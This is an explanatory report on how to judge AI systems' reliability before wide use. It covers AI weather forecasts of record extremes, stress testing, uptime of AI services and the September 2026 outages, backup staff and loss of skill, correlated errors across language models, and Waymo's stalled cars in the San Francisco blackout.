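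*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on records broken by increasing margins. The AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble in forecasting heat generally grew with the margin. But about 99% of WeatherNext 2's gain on heat records two days ahead came from cases in which no record fell, because it assigned lower probability to records that never happened. When heat records did fall, its forecasts were 3% worse than the physics-based ones. Fewer false alarms would help a city that often opens cooling centres unnecessarily, but a city worried about missing a deadly heatwave should give more weight to how the forecasts perform when records fall.

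The evidence for the most extreme heat is limited because there were only 28 cases at the largest margin. For wind, only one of the four AI ensembles outperformed the physics-based ensemble at every margin and lead time.

The choice of reference dataset can also reverse a ranking. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison for the older AI models. On temperature records two days ahead, all three models beat HRES when checked against ERA5 but lost to it when checked against ECMWF's analysis. On wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets.

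Weather stations provide a more direct check, although both ERA5 and the analysis use their measurements. At 5,778 stations, the newer AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of heat records, meaning the recorded temperature was hotter than every forecast in the ensemble. The uncorrected physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%.

Zhang and colleagues' finding therefore holds best for wind forecasts from the older models. It doesn't show that AI models in general fail when weather exceeds past records, and for heat the newer evidence mostly favours AI. A weather service choosing a model should test it on the hazard the service cares about, using data from its own stations.

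### What ECMWF found in its own forecasts

In ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the AI model AIFS had errors 5% to 15% lower than the physics-based model's for most variables. It predicted the paths of tropical cyclones much better but tended to underestimate their strength.

*Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascón, 2026) found that the AI model AIFS forecast temperature extremes in Europe better than the physics-based IFS on flat land and mountain tops, but worse in valleys, where cold air collects on still winter nights. At one valley station, AIFS's night-time forecasts three days ahead were 5.3°C too warm on average, compared with 0.6°C for IFS. At a mountain station 2,511 metres up, AIFS was 1.4°C too cold and IFS was 4.6°C too cold. AIFS also predicted slightly more of the hot extremes but gave many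 more false alarms.

The record heatwaves of summer 2026 were another test. Magnusson (2026), in *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026*, looked at London Heathrow on 26 May and Angers in France on 24 June. In both cases, AIFS's short-range forecasts were warmer than the physics-based model's and closer to the observed temperatures. The physics-based model has underestimated heatwave peaks for years, and ECMWF hasn't found a clear cause. But Heathrow and Angers are only two cases, and AIFS tended to be too warm over Germany that summer.

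AIFS also produced output only every six hours, which is not often enough to estimate the day's highest temperature. So an AI system can be more accurate than the older system without being ready to replace it.

### Running both kinds of model

KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026) advises weather services to use AI and physics-based models in parallel. Each can cover the other's weak spots, such as valleys for AIFS and mountain tops for the physics-based model. Forecasters can also look more closely at cases where the two disagree.

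Suppose the AI misses 30 of 100 record-hot days and the physics-based model misses 40. A service that issues a warning whenever either model predicts a record will miss only the days that both models miss. It will miss about 12 days if the models' misses are independent, but 20 if 20 of the days the AI misses are also missed by the physics-based model. The service will also get false alarms from both models.

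Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems when both start from the same analysis, because an error in it can affect both forecasts. A weather service also can't switch off its physics-based model and keep only the AI model, which needs that analysis, unless the analysis comes from elsewhere. ECMWF is working on a hybrid that feeds AIFS's large-scale weather patterns into the physics-based ensemble.

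### Stress tests and their limits

A buyer can't wait to see an AI system work in every condition before deciding whether to use it. Engineers often run a machine hotter or faster than normal so that failures appear sooner, and Pan and colleagues adapt this method to AI by testing it with heavier use, corrupted inputs and harsher environments. If engineers know how heat speeds up wear in a machine part, they can convert hours of testing into years of ordinary use. Nobody has a general formula of this kind for AI. Stress tests can find faults and compare the AI with the staff it would replace, but they don't directly give a yearly failure rate.

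**Altered inputs.** The city can take recorded calls for which it already knows the right office, add crackle or cut out half-seconds of speech, and play them to both the AI and clerks. This test is inexpensive and isolates the effect of one change. The altered recording must still contain enough information to identify the right office, since a recording that nobody can understand tests only whether the AI asks for help. Artificial crackle may be easier to deal with than a real bad line, on which callers shout and repeat themselves.

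Testers can inject faults into the AI's tools by disconnecting the directory, delaying its replies or loading last year's numbers. The outdated numbers matter most, because software can easily detect a missing reply but not a wrong number that looks normal.

The same method can reveal whether a model relies too much on one input. AIFS used to forecast rain day after day at particular spots, including one in the English Fens, even under clear skies. The false rain was usually 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, according to ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues*, which attributes it to training that gave too much weight to soil moisture. Changing only the soil moisture and checking for new rain might have exposed the fault earlier. ECMWF cut that weight by a factor of 100, which removed the false rain without reducing the model's skill.

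Injected faults cover only what testers have thought of, and combinations quickly become too many to test. Twenty possible faults make 190 pairs.

**Concentrating tests on harsh conditions** gives a more precise error rate for those conditions. A random sample of 3,000 calls would include only about 100 from storm days. If the AI misrouted 12% of those, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. With 1,500 storm calls, it would be less than 2. The city then weights the storm and ordinary results by their shares of all calls to estimate the yearly misrouting rate, as it did when measuring the staff's record.

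The weights come from past weather and may change. If storm calls doubled to 40,000 and the total stayed the same, the AI's yearly rate would rise to 2.2% and the staff's to 2.1%, so the AI would no longer have the lower rate, although neither had changed.

A vendor can test the AI on new places or periods by leaving the calls from one district or storm out of its training data and then testing it on those calls. The vendor has to leave out the whole storm, because an AI trained on some of the storm's calls has already learned from the event. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI weather model trained without the strongest tropical cyclones couldn't forecast Category 5 storms.

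Zhang and colleagues mention a more encouraging case, in which GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented 2024 rainfall well, possibly because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. Weather that breaks a local record may therefore still resemble events in the training data of a global model. Held-out tests also have a practical limit, because the version tested is not the version sold, which will normally have been trained on all the data, including the part held out for the test. A city that buys a general language model may be unable to find out what was in its training data.

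Simulators can test an AI system on events that nobody has recorded. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, until a weather model turned it towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy had turned in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's, which indicates a more intense storm. But an AI can pass a simulated test and still fail in a real storm if the simulator has the same errors as the AI.

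For the phone line, actors could make calls about a leaking dam. To check how realistic the actors are, the city should also have them make ordinary calls and compare how often the AI misroutes those with how often it misroutes real ones. If it misroutes 1.5% of the real calls but only 0.5% of the acted ones, the actors are too easy to understand. If the rates match, the dam calls are more credible, though nobody can be sure how people would speak if the dam really leaked.

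The city should use its staff instead of the AI in any conditions where the AI performs unacceptably worse than they do. This works only if the system can detect those conditions in time, as Waymo's flood recall showed.

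## Keeping the service available

Handing calls back to staff during a storm works only if the phone system is running and enough staff are there to answer. Staff in the hypothetical city kept their line open 99.9% of the time. The AI has to match that record while depending on computers the city doesn't own.

Engineers calculate availability from how often a service fails and how long each repair takes:

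availability = mean time between failures ÷ (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

The time between failures runs from the end of one repair to the start of the next failure. A line that works for 999 hours on average and then takes an hour to repair is available 99.9% of the time.

| Availability | Downtime a year | Calls that arrive during it, at the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 53 minutes | 60 |
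| 99.9% | 8.8 hours | 600 |
| 99.5% | 44 hours | 3,000 |
| 99% | 88 hours | 6,000 |

The same availability percentage can describe very different services. A phone line that is down for 8.8 hours a year could have 105 five-minute outages, and most callers would get through by calling again. It could also have a single 8.8-hour outage during a storm, when calls are at five times their usual volume and 3,000 would go unanswered. The city should therefore limit the length of any single outage as well as the yearly total.

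Restoring service faster helps as much as making failures rarer, and it is usually easier for a buyer to do. The city can't stop its supplier's servers from failing, but if it can move callers to a backup within two minutes, a three-hour failure at the supplier interrupts their service for only two minutes.

### What a second supplier adds

If the line needs both its own equipment, which works 99.9% of the time, and an AI service that works 99.5% of the time, multiplying the two figures gives 99.4% availability. The line would be down about 52.5 hours a year, six times the staff's record. The AI service adds nearly 44 of those hours, during which about 3,000 people would ring. About 1% of calls are urgent, so about 30 urgent callers would get no answer, the same number as the city's yearly limit on dangerous misroutings.

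A product becomes less available as it depends on more services. Nordic APIs' *API Reliability Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a product that needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time, and is therefore available only 99.5% of the time. That drop adds about 35 hours of downtime a year, although the article gives the figure as just over four.

A second AI supplier helps because the line stops only when both are down. If two 99.5% services fail independently, they are down together for 0.005 × 0.005 of the year, or about 0.2 hours. But independence is a strong assumption. Suppose a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a *common-cause failure*, one fault that disables both at once. These shared failures stop the line for 4.4 hours a year, and chance overlaps in the remaining downtime add 0.2, for a total of 4.6 hours.

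| What the phone line depends on | Hours down a year |
|---|---|
| Its own equipment only | 8.8 |
| Its equipment and one AI service | 52.5 |
| Its equipment and either of two independent AI services | 9.0 |
| The same, with a tenth of the AI downtime shared | 13.3 |

A third supplier exposed to the shared faults would save only another 11 minutes a year, so the city gains more by finding out what its two suppliers share than by adding a third.

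The switch between suppliers can also fail, and if it fails one time in 20, it adds about two hours of downtime a year. The second AI also needs to be tested for accuracy on the city's calls, because otherwise it could keep the line open but send callers to the wrong offices.

None of these arrangements meets the city's target of 99.9%, because failures of the line's own equipment already account for all the downtime the target allows. The city could meet the target with better equipment, or by counting the line as open when callers reach the keypad menu. If it counts menu time, it should also report that time separately, or a line that ran on the menu for a month would appear to have had no trouble.

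### The record of AI services

In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every outage that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had reported on their status pages up to August 2024. The official availability figures are flattering because operators such as OpenAI count each minute of a partial outage, one that affects only some users, as 0.3 of a minute. The study also gives the unadjusted minutes, so readers can calculate availability with partial outages counted in full.

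| Service | Availability with partial outages discounted | Hours down a year | With partial outages counted in full | Hours down a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | 99.82% | 16 | 99.58% | 37 |
| ChatGPT | 99.66% | 30 | 99.36% | 56 |
| Anthropic's API | 99.92% | 7 | 99.72% | 24 |
| Claude | 99.84% | 14 | 99.50% | 44 |

(An API is the connection through which a customer's own software, such as the phone line's, uses the model.) The discount is reasonable for an average customer, who escapes most partial outages. But an affected customer loses the whole minute, so the city should plan for a figure between the two.

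Even the fuller count leaves out many smaller incidents that the companies logged, such as raised error rates. Claude had a new incident every 4.8 days on average, and each took 3.2 hours to resolve, so Claude had an open incident nearly 3% of the time. For ChatGPT the figure was nearly 4%. These percentages overstate the harm to users because the companies spent much of that time checking that a repair had worked.

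Incidents peaked between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. Pacific time, and OpenAI and Anthropic had more of them on weekdays. If an American city's phone line is also busiest at those times, being down 0.5% of the time will make it miss more than 0.5% of its calls.

Chu and colleagues found no correlation between outages at different companies' services and concluded that one could serve as a backup for another. Their counts support this for the APIs, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's had outages on the same day only once. The evidence is less clear for the chatbots. ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days, but on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, compared with about three expected by chance. A shared tendency to fail on working days could explain some of the excess. Services from the same company were much poorer backups for each other. When one of Anthropic's three services had an outage, each of the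 others had one the same day over 80% of the time.

These figures are out of date because the models, the data centers and the number of users have all changed. For October 2025 to February 2026, Nordic APIs reports a monitoring firm's estimate that OpenAI's services were available about 99.76% of the time, equivalent to 21 hours of downtime a year. Availability for parts of its API fell to about 98.9% during one stretch. The estimate for the payments company Stripe was 99.99%. These estimates are approximate because the firm derived them from the companies' own incident reports, but they provide no evidence that AI services had become as dependable as older online services.

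The internet-testing company Ookla analyzed 3.7 million problem reports that US users filed with its site Downdetector between January 2025 and mid-April 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot together had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, of which Claude had 39.

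The measure exaggerates the fall in Claude's reliability. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, when far fewer people used it, and those months pull down the median for the whole period, so a tenfold rise could come partly from new users. ChatGPT, which already had a large audience, had only two disruption days in the last quarter, and its typical number of daily reports fell over the year. Ookla's figures are better evidence of how many people an outage affects than of how often outages happen.

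### The outages of 3 September 2026

AI services often fail, but it is unusual for three big ones to go down together, as Walker (2026) remarked in *Widespread AI outage underway* on the morning it happened. The times below are in UTC and come from CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

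| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a data center in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 | 15:17, then a second period of errors | A routing error |

Grok and Claude probably shared a cause, but nobody has established a common one for all three. Grok's owner, SpaceXAI, apologized to unnamed "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic had agreed in May to use all the capacity of one of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centers (Epoch AI, *Colossus 1*, 2026), and it shared a second with SpaceXAI (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*, a Chinese news article by 杨, relays The Information's reporting that construction work had hit a power line and that SpaceX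 described knock-on effects for Anthropic and Google. Anthropic did not name any outside company. Some users reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google did not acknowledge any.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to connect to Memphis. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports a social media theory that people who had lost Grok and Claude rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The 80-minute delay is consistent with that theory, but OpenAI blamed a routing error. A buyer should still take the possibility seriously, because when a large supplier fails, its other customers may all turn to the same backup at once. The city could ask its second supplier to reserve capacity for it.

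The third outage could have been a coincidence, depending on how often each service has incidents. If three independent services were each down 0.5% of the time, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year, so a half-hour overlap would be extremely unlikely. But if each had some kind of incident open 3% of the time, which is closer to the older record for Claude and ChatGPT, the expected overlap would be 14 minutes a year, and one half-hour overlap every couple of years would be unsurprising.

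That morning, a Claude customer with Grok as its backup had no backup for most of the outage. With ChatGPT as its backup, the customer would have had a working service for up to 80% of the outage, depending on the timing of the second period of errors. *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) is therefore too strong in concluding that a second supplier did not work as a backup. Customers did face a longer disruption than OpenAI's first fix suggests. Duke University's IT office confirmed that OpenAI's services had recovered only at 18:33 UTC, more than three hours after that fix (Duke OIT, *AI*, 2026).

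Cornelißen sets three sensible conditions for a backup: it should run on separate infrastructure, be tested beforehand, and require no code change to switch to. The first is difficult to check. When a region of Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, the software company Atlassian had spread its products over several regions, but the products still made hidden calls to the failed one, according to Nordic APIs. A month later, a fault at the network company Cloudflare disrupted parts of OpenAI and also Downdetector, a site that tracks outages.

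A backup can itself cause an outage. *Six days, six outages* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a failure in November 2026 at Workday, which supplies personnel and finance software. An unintended connection between Workday's disaster-recovery system and its live databases caused the failure, which affected more than 10,000 companies. The city should therefore give its backup a separate copy of the office directory and no way to change the original.

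### When the service is up but not usable

Suppliers count a service as available if it answers, so most status pages treat a reply that takes 20 seconds as a success, but a caller who hears 20 seconds of silence will probably hang up. Nordic APIs suggests giving up on a request after five seconds. It also recommends a "circuit breaker", which stops sending requests after five failures in a row and tries again 30 seconds later. At 68 calls an hour, five failures would take over four minutes, and longer at night. Sending a test request every ten seconds would reduce that to about a minute.

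The supplier may also refuse requests. Most suppliers limit how many requests a customer can send each minute, and a surge of calls during a storm could put the city over its limit even while the service works normally for other customers. Safety filters can also block requests, and a call about an explosion or a threat is more likely to trigger one than a call about parking.

Outages, slow answers and refusals add up. Suppose the AI service is up 99.5% of the time, answers 1% of requests too slowly and refuses 0.5%. Only about 98% of requests then get a usable reply, which is equivalent to 174 hours of downtime a year, compared with 44 from outages alone.

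Faults that make answers worse are harder to notice than faults that stop answers altogether. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case. From 5 August 2025, a routing fault sent some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first, this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other faults overlapped with this one. One sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the software discard the most likely next word.

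Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, a month after the fault began. Its usual tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms on different hardware, so users' complaints seemed to contradict one another. The servers kept answering, so an uptime figure would not have shown the problem.

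The city could make 200 test calls a day for which it already knows the right office. If a fault affected 16% of calls, about 32 test calls would go wrong and the city would know the same day. A fault that affected 0.8% would spoil only one or two, which could pass for ordinary errors for weeks. The test calls should also come through several separate connections. Anthropic's routing tended to keep a user on the same server, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others got none, and a tester on an unaffected server would not have noticed the fault.

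The city can then count the line as available only when a test call gets an answer within five seconds and reaches the right office. The resulting availability figure will be lower than the supplier's but fairer to compare with the staff's record.

### People as the backup

The city has to ask how often enough trained clerks will be available, how soon they can start work, and how well they will do the job after months of not doing it.

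Twenty clerks rarely fall ill on the same day, but when an AI service fails, all calls go unanswered at once. Keeping waits short during an outage takes more clerks than the average workload requires. Three clerks can handle 60 three-minute calls an hour, but 68 arrive, so the queue would grow until the AI came back. With four clerks, callers would wait three or four minutes on average, and with five, about 40 seconds. Busy hours and storms would require more clerks.

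Response time matters just as much. If clerks take 30 minutes to log in from home, they can cover most of a three-hour outage but almost none of a 34-minute one, such as the first period of errors at OpenAI. Chu and colleagues found that OpenAI resolved 20% of its incidents within half an hour and Anthropic 37%, while 6% to 8% lasted more than a day. The city therefore needs a backup that takes over within seconds, such as the keypad menu, until the clerks are ready. It also needs enough clerks for a second shift.

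If people covered 90% of the AI's 44 hours of downtime, about 4.4 hours would be left, roughly the same as with a second supplier that shares a tenth of its faults with the first. The same event can also stop both the AI and the people covering for it. A storm that cuts power to a local data center can block the roads staff take to work, and clerks who look up offices in the same online directory as the AI will lose access when it does.

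### Losing practice

The best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centers in Poland that began using AI to spot growths at the end of 2021. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI was introduced, its use was randomized by examination date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

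| Examinations | Number | Share that found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so a lower detection rate is bad for patients. The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

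Random assignment began only after the AI arrived, so it doesn't rule out the possibility that something else that changed over the winter lowered the rate. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that experienced doctors would lose so much skill in three months. The last row of the table gives his view some support. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had before it arrived, although the difference is small enough to be due to chance. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would lower both later rates, but so would a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

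The study is therefore a reason to check for lost skill, but it does not establish how much to expect. A stronger design would include data from the same months at similar clinics that never received the AI.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation reduced. The pilots' control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed. Routing a phone call is also a mental task, so although the clerks will still know how to transfer a caller, they may forget which office deals with fallen trees, or never learn that the responsible office has changed.

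Staff get some practice from the calls the AI refers to them, but mostly on unusual problems. The city could also send a random 5% of ordinary calls to its clerks. That is 30,000 calls a year, or 3,000 for each of ten clerks, and would take 1,500 hours in total. Reviewers can compare the error rate in a sample of these calls with the staff's old rate of 2%, which would reveal a loss of skill before an outage happens.

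### Rehearsing an outage

A rehearsal tests the switch, the backup and the people together. The city could run one like this:

1. Managers write down the pass marks. For example, 95% of callers must reach the menu or a person within a minute, every planted gas-leak call must reach the gas company, and clerks must misroute no more than 3% of calls.

2. Engineers list what each backup depends on, including its data center, network, power supply, login system and directory. They ask both AI suppliers in writing which data centers they use, and mark anything that appears twice.

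3. The first rehearsal takes place on a quiet night with extra clerks on duty. Engineers block the connection to the AI without warning the phone system, because an orderly shutdown would not test whether the system notices. On other nights they delay the AI's replies by 20 seconds, and then make it return wrong offices.

4. The next one takes place on a busy weekday and lasts three hours, about as long as Claude's outage in September. The supervisor knows the date, but the clerks don't. A manager ends the rehearsal if any urgent caller waits more than 30 seconds.

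5. Halfway through, engineers block the second supplier as well, which leaves the menu and the clerks.

6. Engineers reconnect the AI a few calls at a time and run the known-answer test calls before giving it full traffic. Recovery can bring its own problems. After the September outage, some users of Codex had to pair their mobile devices again, as Cornelißen reports.

7. The city records how long it took to notice the failure, how long it took to switch, how many callers hung up and how many reached the wrong office. Someone takes responsibility for each fault, and the city repeats the step that exposed it.

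Two full rehearsals a year are enough to keep people in practice but provide little evidence of how often the automatic switch fails. Even after 20 successes in a row, the failure rate could still be 14%. The city can test the switch alone every week on a handful of calls, and after 60 weeks without a failure it could be reasonably confident that the rate is below 5%. It should restart the count whenever it changes the switch or either supplier.

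## Growing from a pilot to wide use

An AI that handles 100 calls a day well in a pilot may still fail when it takes all 1,644 of the invented city's daily calls. Even if the error rate stays the same, more calls mean more harm from errors. Growth also gives more work to the people who help the AI with difficult cases, and exposes more callers to any fault that every copy of the model shares.

At the city's limit of one dangerous misrouting in 20,000 calls, the pilot would cause about two a year, the full line 30, and fifty cities of the same size 1,500. If the AI only takes over calls that staff used to answer, that is still fewer than the 3,000 that staff would cause at their rate of one in 10,000. The total can rise above the staff's total if the AI also attracts many calls that nobody made before, perhaps because there is no longer a wait.

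Wide use also exposes rare faults. A fault that affects one call in a million would appear about once every 20 months in one city, but about 30 times a year across fifty cities.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose the AI has a 2% chance of misrouting each call, independently of the others. On an average day it misroutes about 33 calls, give or take 6, and the city will rarely see more than 50. Now suppose a different office takes over refuse collection, which accounts for a fifth of calls, and the AI keeps sending those calls to the old one. It misroutes about 329 calls that day. If faults like this occurred on one day in ten and the AI made no other errors, its yearly error rate would still be 2%.

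| | Misrouted on most days | Misrouted on the worst tenth of days | Misrouted over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | About 33 | 40 or more | 12,000 |
| One shared fault, one day in ten | 0 | About 329 | 12,000 |

Errors don't have to be this closely linked to cause trouble. If r is the correlation between errors on any two of the day's n calls, and p is the error rate:

standard deviation = √(n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

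With r = 0 this gives the 6 above, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 24. The day's 1,644 calls then provide only as much evidence about the AI's error rate as 94 independent calls would.

Clerks' mistakes tend to be more independent. If one of the 20 clerks missed the notice about refuse collection, that clerk would misroute about 16 calls a day. If the city forgot to send the notice, all 20 would make the same mistake, but they would probably hear about it from annoyed colleagues within hours. One advantage of shared faults is that a single correction repairs every copy of the AI.

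*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco, one of the incidents behind California's freeway ban. Nobody was hurt. The three entries look more like one failure repeated than three separate ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same risk on a larger scale. A few models now support services in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can affect every service built on it.

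### Do different models make different mistakes?

Running more copies of one model adds little. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of a model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies do better, but they still make many of the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is expected because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. More worryingly for buyers, the more accurate models made more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create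 Riskier Systems* (2026) found the same pattern among AI agents in financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weaker models from the same company.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another. Their combined votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes, and the majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. For people, the figure was 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which supports the idea that people's errors are more independent. But Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, so mistakes that most people shared counted as correct, which makes people's errors look more independent than they are.

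Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), about two and a half times what the pairwise correlations predicted. No system that picks or votes among the models' answers can be right on those problems. The count is small, and any mistakes in the official answers would produce the same pattern.

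Software developers have a similar problem. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together far more often than chance would explain. It also cites Hatton's later finding that using several versions can still improve reliability. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test of 12 models in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs helped, but less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

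Jo (2026) disputes how such results should be read, showing in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the excess agreement between models can almost disappear under a different baseline for independence. For example, if some questions are harder than others, independent models will still tend to fail on the same ones. This objection matters for claims that AI models are unusually alike, but it matters less to the city, because callers reach the wrong office whether two AIs share a blind spot or the call was hard.

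The city can calculate what a second AI would add from the two error rates and the correlation between the errors, using a formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

In tests of 15 models, pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly under another way of reading the models' judgements. The models' individual error rates mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

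For rare errors, the correlation matters much more. If two AIs each misroute 2% of the city's calls:

| Correlation between their errors | Both wrong | Calls a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | 240 |
| 0.26 | 0.55% | 3,300 |
| 0.36 | 0.75% | 4,500 |

Choosing a different family would therefore remove about a quarter of the joint errors, if correlations measured on much harder questions also hold for phone calls. This would help, but it would still leave nearly 14 times as many joint errors as there would be if the two AIs erred independently. The city should run both AIs on the same recorded calls and count the joint errors, rather than assume that AIs from different companies make different mistakes.

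### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, nearly a third of the city's total. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But a surge in the cars' requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go created a backlog, which left some cars waiting at junctions.

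In a filing to the state's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that it detected the first dark traffic signals at about noon and had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or recalling them to depots.

Accounts of how many cars stalled differ because some count stops and others count vehicles.

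| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | Waymo cars that drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. | Waymo's filing |
| 1,593 | Stops of two minutes or more by those cars | Waymo's filing |
| "Over 1500" | Robotaxis stalled | City transportation authority |
| At least 63 | Retrievals by hand | City transportation authority |

SFCTA, the transportation authority, must have counted stops as cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. Nobody has published how many of those cars stalled at least once. Waymo also says that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. The remaining 4% would be about 64 stops, which matches the city's count of retrievals. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the figures as a trade secret.

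Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have stopped fewer than once for every four signals they crossed. A test that scored each crossing separately could have given them a respectable result without showing what would happen when hundreds of cars needed help on the same evening.

### What the city found

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. An ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building, and immobilized cars delayed public transit in seven incidents.

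Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The hotline was supposed to help clear stalled cars, but the same event overloaded it too.

Reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Refusing new passengers doesn't remove the cars already on the street. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., before the backlog that Waymo describes, had to move a Waymo out of the way, so a shortage of remote staff in the evening can't explain every blockage.

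The agency draws cautious conclusions from its records. The blackout caused gridlock, and emergency calls rose by about 40%, mostly for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. Staff had more urgent work than writing reports, so the count of 42 incidents is probably too low. Nobody has compared those incidents with the number of emergency vehicles that human drivers delayed that evening.

### Why the support failed

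Waymo says that it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. The blackout showed that the requests no longer suited a fleet of this size. They made each car safer, but they also made all the cars depend on the same group of people. The Voice of San Francisco reports from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Even if all of them had been working that evening, there would have been only one for every 12 cars in the affected area, and they also had to support other cities.

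Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, called it an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure, according to Fortune. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. Waymo told the hearing that it had wanted to get passengers to their destinations first, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity were too optimistic. Koopman has the better argument, because Waymo could have stopped accepting new passengers while finishing the trips already under way, without relying on anyone's forecast.

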